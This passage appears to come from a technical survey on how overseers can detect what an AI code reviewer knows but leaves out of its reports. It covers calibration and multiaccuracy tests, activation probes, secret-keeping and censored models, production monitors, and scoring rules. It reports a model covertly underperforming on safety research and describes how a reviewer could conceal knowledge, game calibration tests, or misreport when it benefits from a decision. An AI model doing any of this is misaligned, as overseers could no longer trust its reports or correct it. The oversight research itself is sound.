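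The overseer may not know how to divide the cases. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that learns the regions from data. It arranges cases so that those with similar errors lie close together, then averages the errors of neighbouring cases. It penalises neighbourhoods that are too small, because otherwise each case could become its own neighbourhood and chance errors would look systematic. On artificial data with three hidden clusters, the estimated errors correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, although the overall calibration plot looked nearly perfect. In tests of 12 language models on four benchmarks, the method found hidden regions of over- and underconfidence in many, but not all, combinations of model and benchmark.

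Such a region shows that the inputs contain information the ratings leave out, but the reviewer may never have detected it. An overseer who wants to know what the reviewer has worked out needs evidence from the reviewer's choices or activations.

### Comparing reports with actions

A reviewer that uses the hidden split in its decisions reveals the split. The test mentioned earlier, which Yamin and colleagues published in February 2026, relies on this and requires no assumption about how bad the reviewer thinks a missed flaw is.

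They start from a broad model of an agent that is roughly rational. Let b be its belief, U(a, b) the expected utility of action a under that belief, and q(a) the probability that it takes action a. The agent chooses these probabilities to maximise

Σₐ q(a) U(a, b) − C(q),

where C is a convex function. Different choices of C describe agents that act with random noise, agents whose preferences vary in ways an observer can't see, and agents that are reluctant to depart from a default policy, as many language models are after training. In all of them, a case affects the agent's choice only through b.

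From this follows their central proposition. Once the belief is fixed, the action carries no further information about the outcome:

P(action | belief, outcome) = P(action | belief).

If actions still help predict outcomes among cases with the same reported probability, then that probability cannot be the belief of any agent of this kind, whatever its utilities.

In the example, the overseer would ask for ratings in one set of conversations and for decisions in another, describing a missed flaw as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer rates every change 0.10 but blocks the 200 risky ones and deploys the rest. Of the changes it blocks, 45% are flawed, compared with 1.25% of those it deploys. Predicting flaws from both the rating and the action gives a squared error 34% lower than predicting them from the rating alone.

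The condition is close to one that DeGroot and Fienberg gave for two forecasters, where the second is redundant if hearing both always leads to the same probability as hearing the first alone. Here the action takes the place of the second forecaster. Even an informative report can fail this condition. In an example of DeGroot's, two calibrated experts each say only 25% or 75%, but the event happens exactly when they agree, so anyone who hears both knows for certain whether it will happen.

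### What the clinical experiments found

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to medical diagnosis. Two of their datasets came from real patients, one with electrocardiograms and diagnoses of structural heart disease, the other with diabetes records. They generated the other two from probability models that a paediatric expert built for children with fever and for crying babies. They drew 200 cases from each dataset and repeated the questions five times. The models being tested gave a probability that the patient had the condition and, separately, chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

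A statistical model predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability. The table shows the percentage by which its squared error fell when it also received the action. A negative number means adding the action made the predictions worse.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
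| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 | 15.2 |

A direct statistical test of independence found leftover information in all 16 combinations. The improvement in prediction is a better guide to how much that information matters, and it was clearly above zero in only eight. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the improvement was substantial on heart disease and small elsewhere. So in most of these tasks, the stated probability captured most of what the stronger models used in their decisions.

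Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the leftover information. We would expect this from the theory of refinement, because recalibration changes the number given to each group of patients without separating patients who had received the same number.

A reviewer can fail the test without concealing anything. It might give higher priority to payment software and so block changes to it more readily. If those changes are also flawed more often, its blocks will predict flaws even though it has no unreported belief about them. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can't tell this reviewer from one with a hidden belief, and they count any predictive information in the choices as part of the belief. A reviewer can also fail because its stated probability varies from one conversation to the next. A single report is then an imperfect measurement of its belief, and the action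 can add information because it is a second measurement.

Passing proves even less, since an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random also passes because its actions predict nothing. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a condition that actions must respond to beliefs. For example, as the stated probability of a flaw rises, the reviewer should shift towards actions that are relatively better when there is a flaw. In their experiments, nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated it.

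They also prove that, without assumptions about the agent's utilities, these two conditions are all that anyone can test from reports, actions and outcomes in a single decision task. If both hold, some roughly rational agent with exactly the reported beliefs would produce the same data. The data are then compatible with honest reporting, but a sufficiently sophisticated agent could also produce them while deliberately misreporting.

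In the code-review example, the reviewer could hide what it knows simply by treating all 1,000 changes alike, as its ratings imply it should. An overseer could also miss the split by running the test with the wrong relative severity for the two errors. If she tells the reviewer that both are equally bad, it should deploy every change even if it uses all it knows, so she can't detect the split from its actions. She should vary the relative severity widely enough that any useful information would change some of the reviewer's decisions.

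### Groups drawn from activations

If the reviewer doesn't act on the split, the overseer can look for it in the activations by using them to define groups and requiring multiaccuracy for those groups. Grouping the changes by facts about them, such as author or programming language, may not reveal the split. If 10% of each author's changes are flawed, and 10% of those in each language, a rating of 0.10 is right for all these groups, however well the activations separate the flawed changes.

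In the more general form of multiaccuracy that *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) uses, the prediction errors must be nearly uncorrelated with every function c in a named collection:

|E[c(x) (y − p(x))]| ≤ ε.

Let c equal 1 for the changes that the activations place in the risky group and 0 for the others. That group makes up 0.2 of all changes, and its flaw rate is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 above its rating. The violation is therefore

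0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07,

and the reviewer fails at any margin below 0.07. This is an application of the theory of multiaccuracy. It is not a published guarantee that such a test will find what a language model leaves out of its reports.

The theory allows groups of this kind. The tests of Dwork and colleagues use only the description of each case, but the overseer can make that description as detailed as she likes, so she can include the reviewer's activations. To find out whether a change belongs to the risky group, she runs the reviewer on it and applies a probe to the activations. This requires much less access than code-access OI, which lets tests examine the predictor's entire program.

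The test could work as follows:

1. Train a probe on the activations for past changes whose flaws are now known.
2. Choose the cutoff that defines the risky group.
3. Apply the probe to new changes and audit some of those in the group.
4. Compare the fraction that are flawed with the average rating.

Steps 1 and 3 must use different changes. A model has so many activations that a probe can separate almost any small set of flawed and sound changes by chance. A group chosen using known outcomes would therefore show a violation even if the reviewer had no hidden knowledge.

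The overseer could easily confirm a violation as large as the one in the example by auditing 20 new changes from the risky group. She would find six or more flaws about 94% of the time at the true rate of 45%, but only about 1% of the time if the rating of 0.10 were right.

The overseer can also use the probe's output directly instead of dividing the changes into two groups. If c(x) is the decoded probability, 0.45 or 0.0125, the violation is 0.031, which is how much the Brier score would improve if the reviewer reported the split. The test therefore measures how much more informative the reports could have been, but it only partly checks the stronger requirement described earlier, that the internal state should add nothing once the overseer has the report. To meet that requirement in full, a reviewer would have to pass for every function of its report and internal state, and a real audit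 covers only the functions that the overseer's probes can compute.

The published method most similar to this test is that of Fedorova and colleagues, which draws its groups from a model's written reasoning. They prove that adding groups can lower the squared error only if the new groups carry information about errors that the original groups left uncorrected. Even signs of an attempt to hide a hallucination could define useful groups, if they correlate with errors in the score. The same should be true of groups drawn from activations, although written reasoning has the advantage that people can read it and judge whether a group makes sense.

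### What a violation means

A violation of 0.07 shows that the activations carry information about flaws that is missing from the ratings. It doesn't show that the reviewer connected that information with flaws, since a probe also learns from its labels. If changes that use one library are often flawed, the probe can pick them out from activations that merely record which library was used. She can check for this by training a similar classifier on simple features of the code instead of the reviewer's activations. If that classifier finds the risky group just as well, the activations reveal little about what the reviewer has worked out.

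A violation also doesn't show why the reviewer left the information out. The reviewer may have learned to give the overall rate when unsure, or it may be disposed to withhold what it has found. In both cases, the activations could separate the same two groups, and the violation would be 0.07. Showing that the concealment was deliberate therefore requires other evidence.

As with the coding agent's changes, detecting a violation in a small group requires a small margin. If ten changes contain planted backdoors and the reviewer's activations identify them perfectly, a rating of 0.10 for each produces a violation of only 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. The overseer would also miss information that depends on a combination of features too complicated for her probe.

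Finally, the test is only as reliable as the record of outcomes. Suppose audits find only one flaw in ten, in both groups. The recorded flaw rates are then 4.5% and 0.125%, and a reviewer that reports 0.01 for every change looks calibrated. The measured violation shrinks from 0.07 to 0.2 × 0.035 = 0.007. In the vault example, it could disappear.

The table applies each requirement and test to the reviewer that rates all 1,000 changes 0.10.

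| Requirement or test | Result for this reviewer | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated reports | Passes | Ratings that differ from the flaw rate | Differences between changes with the same rating |
| Decision calibration | Passes at both cost ratios | Wrong forecasts of loss under the named costs | Differences between changes with the same rating, and errors that matter only under other costs |
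| Brier score | 0.090, compared with 0.059 for the split | Reports that are less informative than a rival's | Whether the reviewer could have reported more |
| Multiaccuracy for authors and languages | Passes if 10% of the changes in each group are flawed | Wrong average ratings in those groups | Information that cuts across those groups |
| Reports compared with actions | Fails if it blocks only the risky changes, passes if it treats all changes alike | Information that affects choices but is missing from reports | Information the reviewer doesn't act on, and consistent pretence |
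| Multiaccuracy for activation groups | Fails by 0.07 | Information in the activations that is missing from reports | Information the probe can't read, very small groups, and flaws that nobody finds |

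## What has been found by looking inside models

Researchers have looked in real language models for the pattern in the invented example, where a reviewer rates every change 0.10 even though its activations distinguish the risky ones. They mostly ask the models questions whose answers the researchers already know. They often find information that the models' answers don't show, but some of it can be found without looking inside the model.

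### Ranking answers from inside and outside

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one. The measure, K, is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external scoring method uses only the probabilities the model gives to words in its output, while an internal method can use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

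One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. There were two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put three pairs in the right order. Ranking them by its probability of replying "True" when asked whether each answer was correct put five pairs in the right order. A linear probe on the activations ordered all eight correctly.

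The full study covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. The probe, which they trained on separate questions, beat the best of three external methods in all 12 combinations of model and subject, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

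In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. This limits how much an overseer can gain by sampling many answers and using the probe to pick one. Doing so raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

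The definition covers every possible external method, but the study could test only a few, so a better way of questioning the models might narrow the gap. The probe also had labelled examples to learn from, while the external methods used the model's probabilities as they were. K measures only the order of the answers. In the bus example, the probe gave the two correct answers scores of 0.465 and 0.080, so an overseer who accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected both.

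### A model that always answered yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, chose a task that leaves less room for such doubts. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time.

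A probe trained on the activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones very well. The researchers used 30 logical structures, training the probe on 29 and testing it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. The probe's AUC was 0.964. This is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing would give 0.5.

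They then looked for the point at which the information disappeared. Before a model picks a word, it computes a score, or logit, for every word it could use. The margin is

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO),

and a model that has to choose between the two words answers YES when m is above zero. The margin alone had an AUC of 0.887, with no probe and no training. It was lower for invalid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200. On average it lay 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change.

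Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. With this threshold, the model should answer YES only if the margin m is above about 2.93, where YES is nearly 19 times as probable as NO. Changing the threshold raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%, almost four-fifths of the gain from using the probe, which reached 89.8%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well.

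Showing the model four worked examples raised its accuracy to 81.4% in much the same way. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above the threshold, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

| Model | Accuracy of its answers | Accuracy with a fitted threshold | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
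|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe added little in the larger models. The 8B model did worse than the 4B one because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The researchers also varied the prompt wording, answer labels and option order for five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the margin moved away from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the margin's ranking of the conclusions changed much less.

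Changing the threshold didn't always help. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. No threshold would fix this, but an overseer with labelled cases could reverse the ranking.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Their conclusion is convincing for their task, but it doesn't explain the 40% gap. K depends only on the order of the answers, so a misplaced threshold can't lower it, and the probe also beat the probability of "True", an external method that is close to a margin. More of a model's internal information may fail to reach its output when it recalls an obscure record label than when it checks a short argument.

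### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information about the truth, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three regimes. They call information "concealed" when the output doesn't reflect it, whatever the reason, so the word doesn't imply intent.

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | Correct the output probabilities or move the threshold |
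| Concealed | Close to guessing | Ranks cases well | Read the activations |
| Absent | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | Use a better model or allow more reasoning |

When the model is miscalibrated, testing for either requirement exposes the problem. Suppose the code reviewer gives each of the 900 sound changes a 0.001 probability of being flawed and each of the 100 flawed ones a probability of 0.01. An overseer who thinks a missed flaw is 19 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.05, so she deploys everything. She expects to miss about two flaws but misses 100. She could use her records to lower the threshold to 0.005, which would catch every flaw with no false alarms.

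However, the two requirements can lead to different repairs. If she asks only for decision calibration under this one loss, adding 0.098 to every rating is enough. All the ratings are then close to 0.10, so she blocks every change and loses 900 units, exactly as predicted. If she asks for calibrated beliefs, she has to check the two ratings separately. She finds that none of the changes with one rating are flawed and all of the changes with the other are, and her loss falls to zero. The original ratings already separated the two groups, but she could achieve decision calibration under this one loss without checking for that.

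In the concealed regime, the reviewer rates every change 0.10 and meets both requirements. It does the same when the information is absent, so the overseer can distinguish the two cases only from the reviewer's activations.

Villuri and colleagues tested whether their method could also give a null result. In their task, an ant moves a few steps on a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position was the right one for some other path, so the position alone didn't show whether the answer was right. On paths of four to six steps, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On paths of two or three steps, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. On these shorter paths, a larger share of the available information was concealed than in the logic task, although less information was available.

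Some concealment also remained in the 4B model. It got 82 of the 1,200 logic questions wrong, and the probe got 52 of those right. But the probe made about 60 errors in all, so it must have got about 30 questions wrong that the model answered correctly. An overseer who replaced the model's answers with the probe's would gain less than two percentage points of accuracy.

### What a probe may be reading

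A probe can succeed without detecting anything the model has worked out about the question. For instance, negating a true sentence often makes it sound implausible whatever the premises are. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a new probe, its AUC was still 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. On negated conclusions, the probe trained without premises reached 0.933. Much of the signal therefore came from the candidate conclusion itself. The premises made the clearest difference when the edit only swapped roles, leaving a grammatical sentence with the same words. In those cases, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

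The problem is worse when models write their own answers, which is how researchers have usually tested for hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions, then tried to predict which were correct, using a probe and, separately, a simple classifier based only on ten features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4B model under strict marking, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947, while the probe had 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so many of the errors were visible in the text.

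The results also depend on how answers are labeled. If a keyword match decides which answers count as correct, the label depends partly on an answer's wording, and activations that encode the wording will seem to encode its truth. With such labels, the probe's AUC was 0.856 on new logical structures, close to the simple classifier's 0.870. When two stronger language models judged the answers instead, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and different predictors performed best. An overseer who trains a probe on past code reviews faces the same risk if "flawed" means only that an automatic scanner flagged the code.

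Even with good labels, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. The probes in this study show only correlation, since the researchers didn't edit the activations to see whether the answers changed. The margin is better evidence of use. If it differs between valid and invalid conclusions, whatever distinguishes them must have influenced the output, even when the final word is always YES. The additional information that only the probe picks up might have no effect.

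### Whether to call it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These experiments provide evidence mostly about accuracy. The logic probe also does fairly well on uniformity, because it worked on structures that were not in its training data, across 20 subject areas. It separated conclusions from their negations with an AUC of about 0.99, which is some evidence of coherence, but part of that separation reflects how negated sentences sound. The margin supports use, at least for the part of the information that reaches the output.

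The evidence from factual questions is more limited. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, because sampling and grading 1,000 answers already took a lot of computation, so they couldn't check whether the ranking held when a question was reworded. They also didn't test related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. For the answers the models never produced, there is no sign that the information guided what they wrote.

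These models seem to contain hidden knowledge, but calling it a belief requires more, and the difference matters to an overseer. She can use any reliable signal to find flawed code, even one the reviewer ignores. But if she wants to predict what the reviewer will do, or to accuse it of withholding something, the signal has to affect the reviewer's behaviour.

### Knowledge that training never taught a model to express

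A model may fail to express its internal knowledge because it never learned how. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese texts, with no later training to make it a helpful assistant. They measured its perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts less well, on three kinds of prompt, with 92 of each. Perplexity averaged 31 for real historical events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for real events with one fictional detail, such as a famous poet presenting the emperor with the art of flying.

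However, the model expressed doubt more often about familiar questions than unfamiliar ones, using phrases such as "not known" in 8.3% of its answers to the former and 3.5% of its answers to the latter. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that it learned a convention from the old texts, where officials call themselves foolish and ignorant before giving a detailed and confident answer. The two percentages come from successive stages of a single training run, so the difference is only suggestive, but none of the seven English and Japanese models they also tested expressed doubt where it was warranted either.

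The perplexity result may reflect familiar phrases as well as knowledge of history, since a phrase from one of the real prompts occurs 40 times in the training texts and one from an invented prompt never occurs. An overseer could also obtain the result without reading activations, because it comes from the model's output probabilities. If those probabilities show a distinction that the model doesn't express in words, that is weak evidence that the model intends to hide anything.

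### Models trained to keep a secret

To study deliberate concealment, researchers have trained models to do it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model that use a piece of information but deny having it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never says the word.
- One follows an instruction written in an encoded form and won't reveal what the instruction was.
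- One gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret. In some trials it also received information from the secret-keeper's activations, such as the words that the middle layers seemed to favour. In ordinary conversations where the secret-keeper was using its secret, this information helped the auditor in most settings. The same information taken from the original model, before the secret training, gave little or no help, so the signal came from the secret.

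Simple tricks with the text worked better. When the auditor started the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model continue, or had it write the user's next message, the success rate was above 90% for the encoded instruction and for gender. These tricks worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it. Asking for the word in another language helped.

Reading activations was less effective when the auditor asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little for the tools to find. An overseer who suspects that a model reviewing code is hiding backdoors should therefore read its activations during the review, when it can use what it knows about them, as well as during questioning.

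The internal methods looked much better in an earlier draft of the study. Two of the models had been trained almost entirely on material about the secret, which left traces of it throughout their activations. When Cywiński and colleagues added at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, most of that advantage disappeared. The same problem could affect any test of a monitor on a specially trained model.

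### Censored models

Companies have also released models that withhold information, which gives researchers a more natural test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often state falsehoods or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the facts.

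The researchers had a language model generate questions and chose 90 that a censored model often got wrong. They used an uncensored model's answers to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention, and counted how many of these facts appeared correctly in ten responses to each question. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking stated 26% of them without special treatment and 73% after further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Since none of that training mentioned the censored subjects, the facts must already have been in the model.

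Several of the best methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Putting 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs before the real question helped a lot, but so did unrelated chat. Another successful method dropped the usual conversation format and had the model complete a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked well on the artificial secrets, made the two smaller Qwen models less honest, and no method removed all the falsehoods.

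Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect the false answers instead of preventing them. The simplest method, self-classification, was to show a censored model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Asking the censored model directly to confess was less reliable, and the 8B model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes did slightly worse than self-classification on the 32B model and about equally well on the 8B one. The probes were trained on pairs of identical statements unrelated to Chinese politics, one made after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate.

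A censored model can thus give a false answer but report fairly accurately whether that answer is true. This helps an overseer who requires calibrated reports, provided she asks whether the answer is true. The reports are probably accurate because the censorship training covered answers to users but not judgements about other models' answers. A model whose own goals favour hiding a backdoor could give both a misleading answer and a misleading report.

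OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that one of the company's models, which had not been trained to withhold things, did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Monitors in use

A probe can detect only what its trainers chose to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method without that restriction. One copy of a model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from only that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

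The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be faithful or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. An overseer can't test a description for calibration directly, because it isn't a probability. She could use descriptions to group cases, as Fedorova and colleagues did with written reasoning, and check the calibration of the model's ratings within each group.

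Other monitors are designed to detect one kind of misconduct, such as reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The company built probes that detect this signal as the model works.

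The need for such monitors is growing because the text that models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. As of December 2026, Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on translating activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

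Even with a fairly accurate monitor, an overseer must decide what to do about the responses it flags. Casademunt and colleagues set their probes to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary responses. Suppose a code reviewer handles 100,000 changes, ten of which contain backdoors, and a monitor with the same false alarm rate catches nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 harmless changes, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Blocking everything it flags makes sense only if missing a backdoor is more than about 111 times as bad as blocking a harmless change.

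## What happens when a model is rewarded for passing the test

Monitors look for what a reviewer leaves out of its reports. An overseer would need them less if she could set the reviewer's incentives so that honest, complete reports always earned the highest reward. Rules that do this for a single forecast have existed for decades, but they rely on assumptions that an AI reviewer can easily violate.

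### Paying for the true probability

Suppose the reviewer believes that a change has probability p of being flawed and reports q. Its expected Brier score, which it wants to keep low, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The Brier score is strictly proper because the report q affects only the last term, which is zero only when q = p. If a model assigns a 24% chance to a change being flawed, reporting 0.24 gives an expected score of 0.182, where lower is better. Reporting 0.10 raises the expected score to 0.202.

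Other reasonable-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty for the same change is 0.24(1 − q) + 0.76q = 0.24 + 0.52q. This is lowest at q = 0, so the reviewer minimizes its expected penalty by reporting that the change is certainly sound.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's only incentive is its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who also have a stake in what the decision maker does with the forecast. Suppose the overseer blocks every change rated above 0.05, and the reviewer benefits if this one is deployed. Reporting 0.04 instead of its actual estimate of 0.24 adds only 0.20² = 0.04 to its expected penalty, so the reviewer does better by lying if the benefit from deployment is larger than that.

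Boutilier proposes compensating the expert for any decision it dislikes, so that only the score affects its report. The overseer must then know how strongly the reviewer prefers each decision, which she can't infer from its choices alone because of the identification problem. Bengio and colleagues instead require consequence-invariance, in an attempt to train a predictor that has no such preferences.

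### Passing without knowing anything

Calibration error is not a proper score, and by Sandroni's result, calibration is one of the tests a forecaster can pass without knowing anything about the subject. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which can choose any sequence of outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast value is then at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency of rain.

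Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who picks her numbers partly at random can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather. Randomizing works because even an adversary who controlled the weather would have to choose it before knowing which number would come up.

The minimax theorem of game theory helps explain this surprising result. If Nature had to reveal the chance of rain each day before the forecast, the forecaster could repeat that number, suitably rounded, and be calibrated in the long run. The theorem implies that in a finite game between two opponents who may both randomise, it makes no difference who reveals a strategy first. Some randomised forecasting method must therefore do about as well when Nature reveals nothing.

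A code reviewer could use such a strategy only if someone kept telling it which of the changes it had reviewed were flawed, and it might need a long record to pass the test. For a single batch, it needs to know only the overall rate of flawed changes, like the constant reviewer.

Requiring good decisions instead doesn't prevent this, because the sequential forecasts of Kleinberg and colleagues also work when an adversary chooses the outcomes. These forecasts must also be random, because Nature can defeat any fixed rule in the same way as before.

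### Outcomes that nobody sees

When the overseer blocks a change, she may never learn whether it was flawed. With a threshold of 0.05, she deploys the 800 changes that the three-number reviewer rates 0.02, and eventually learns of their flaws. She blocks the other 200, and her record would be the same whether the reviewer had rated them all 0.06 or all 0.99.

Training on this record rewards the reviewer for distorting its ratings. If it receives the Brier penalty for deployed changes and nothing for blocked ones, its best policy is to rate everything above 0.05, which blocks every change and leaves its ratings untested. If it instead receives 1 minus the penalty for each deployed change and nothing for a blocked one, its best policy is to rate every change low enough to be deployed. For a change with a 60% chance of being flawed by the reviewer's own estimate, an honest rating then scores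 nothing, while a rating of 0.04 scores about 0.45 on average.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays her for improving the forecast for whichever project it chooses. If she is honest, it chooses wind, and she earns nothing because her forecast for wind matches the current one. If she is honest about solar but says that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9. Paying for accuracy therefore rewards her for misleading the company into choosing the worse project.

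Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can fully solve this problem if some actions have no chance of being taken. Two experts who disagree only about such an action expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report is best for both, even though it can't be honest for both.

Their remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken and to divide each score by that chance. The overseer could deploy a random 2% of the changes rated above 0.05 and multiply the penalty on each by 50. If s is the penalty for a rating when the change goes out, the reviewer's expected penalty is

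0.02 × 50s = s,

the same as if she deployed every change.

She would deploy about four of the 200 risky changes this way. Since 42% of the risky changes are flawed and a missed flaw is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, this would add about 30 units to her loss of 420. She would also learn very little from four changes. Each flaw among them counts as 50, so finding one flaw instead of two would lower her estimate for the whole group from 100 to 50.

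The expected loss is much higher when the action is dangerous. If a backdoor is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, deploying a change with a 60% chance of containing a backdoor has an expected loss of 6,000 units. Under the theorem, she can make the random share as small as she likes, but at one in 10,000 she would get only one test for every 50,000 changes the reviewer rates, and that test would count 10,000 times.

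Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam and picks it at random. Marking a question does no harm. In code review, the overseer can sometimes do something similar by sending a random share of the blocked changes to an engineer and weighting the results in the same way. Each inspection incurs half the loss of a false alarm. This works for flaws that an engineer can find, but inspection won't produce the missing outcomes if a flaw appears only in use or if tampering hides it, as in the vault example.

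### Paying for a recommendation

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what an overseer can achieve if she always follows an expert's advice. The expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the overseer pays the expert according to what happens.

Scoring the prediction with the Brier rule would encourage bad advice. Suppose the best plan has four equally likely outcomes, while a bad plan always leads to the same bad outcome. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the score, where higher is better, an honest prediction scores 1/4 on average for the best plan and 1 for the bad one. The expert will recommend the bad plan because its outcome is easier to predict.

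They prove that if a payment rule never rewards bad advice, it can strictly reward honesty about only two features of the decision: which action is best, and how much utility to expect from it. It can't also reward an honest probability for a particular outcome. The rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In a simple version for projects with positive value, the expert reports an expected utility m, receives m shares that each pay the utility actually obtained, and pays m²/2 for them. If the true expectation is μ, the expert expects to earn

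mμ − m²/2,

which is highest at m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. A plan worth 4 earns 8 and a plan worth 3 earns 4.5, so the expert should recommend the better plan and value it honestly.

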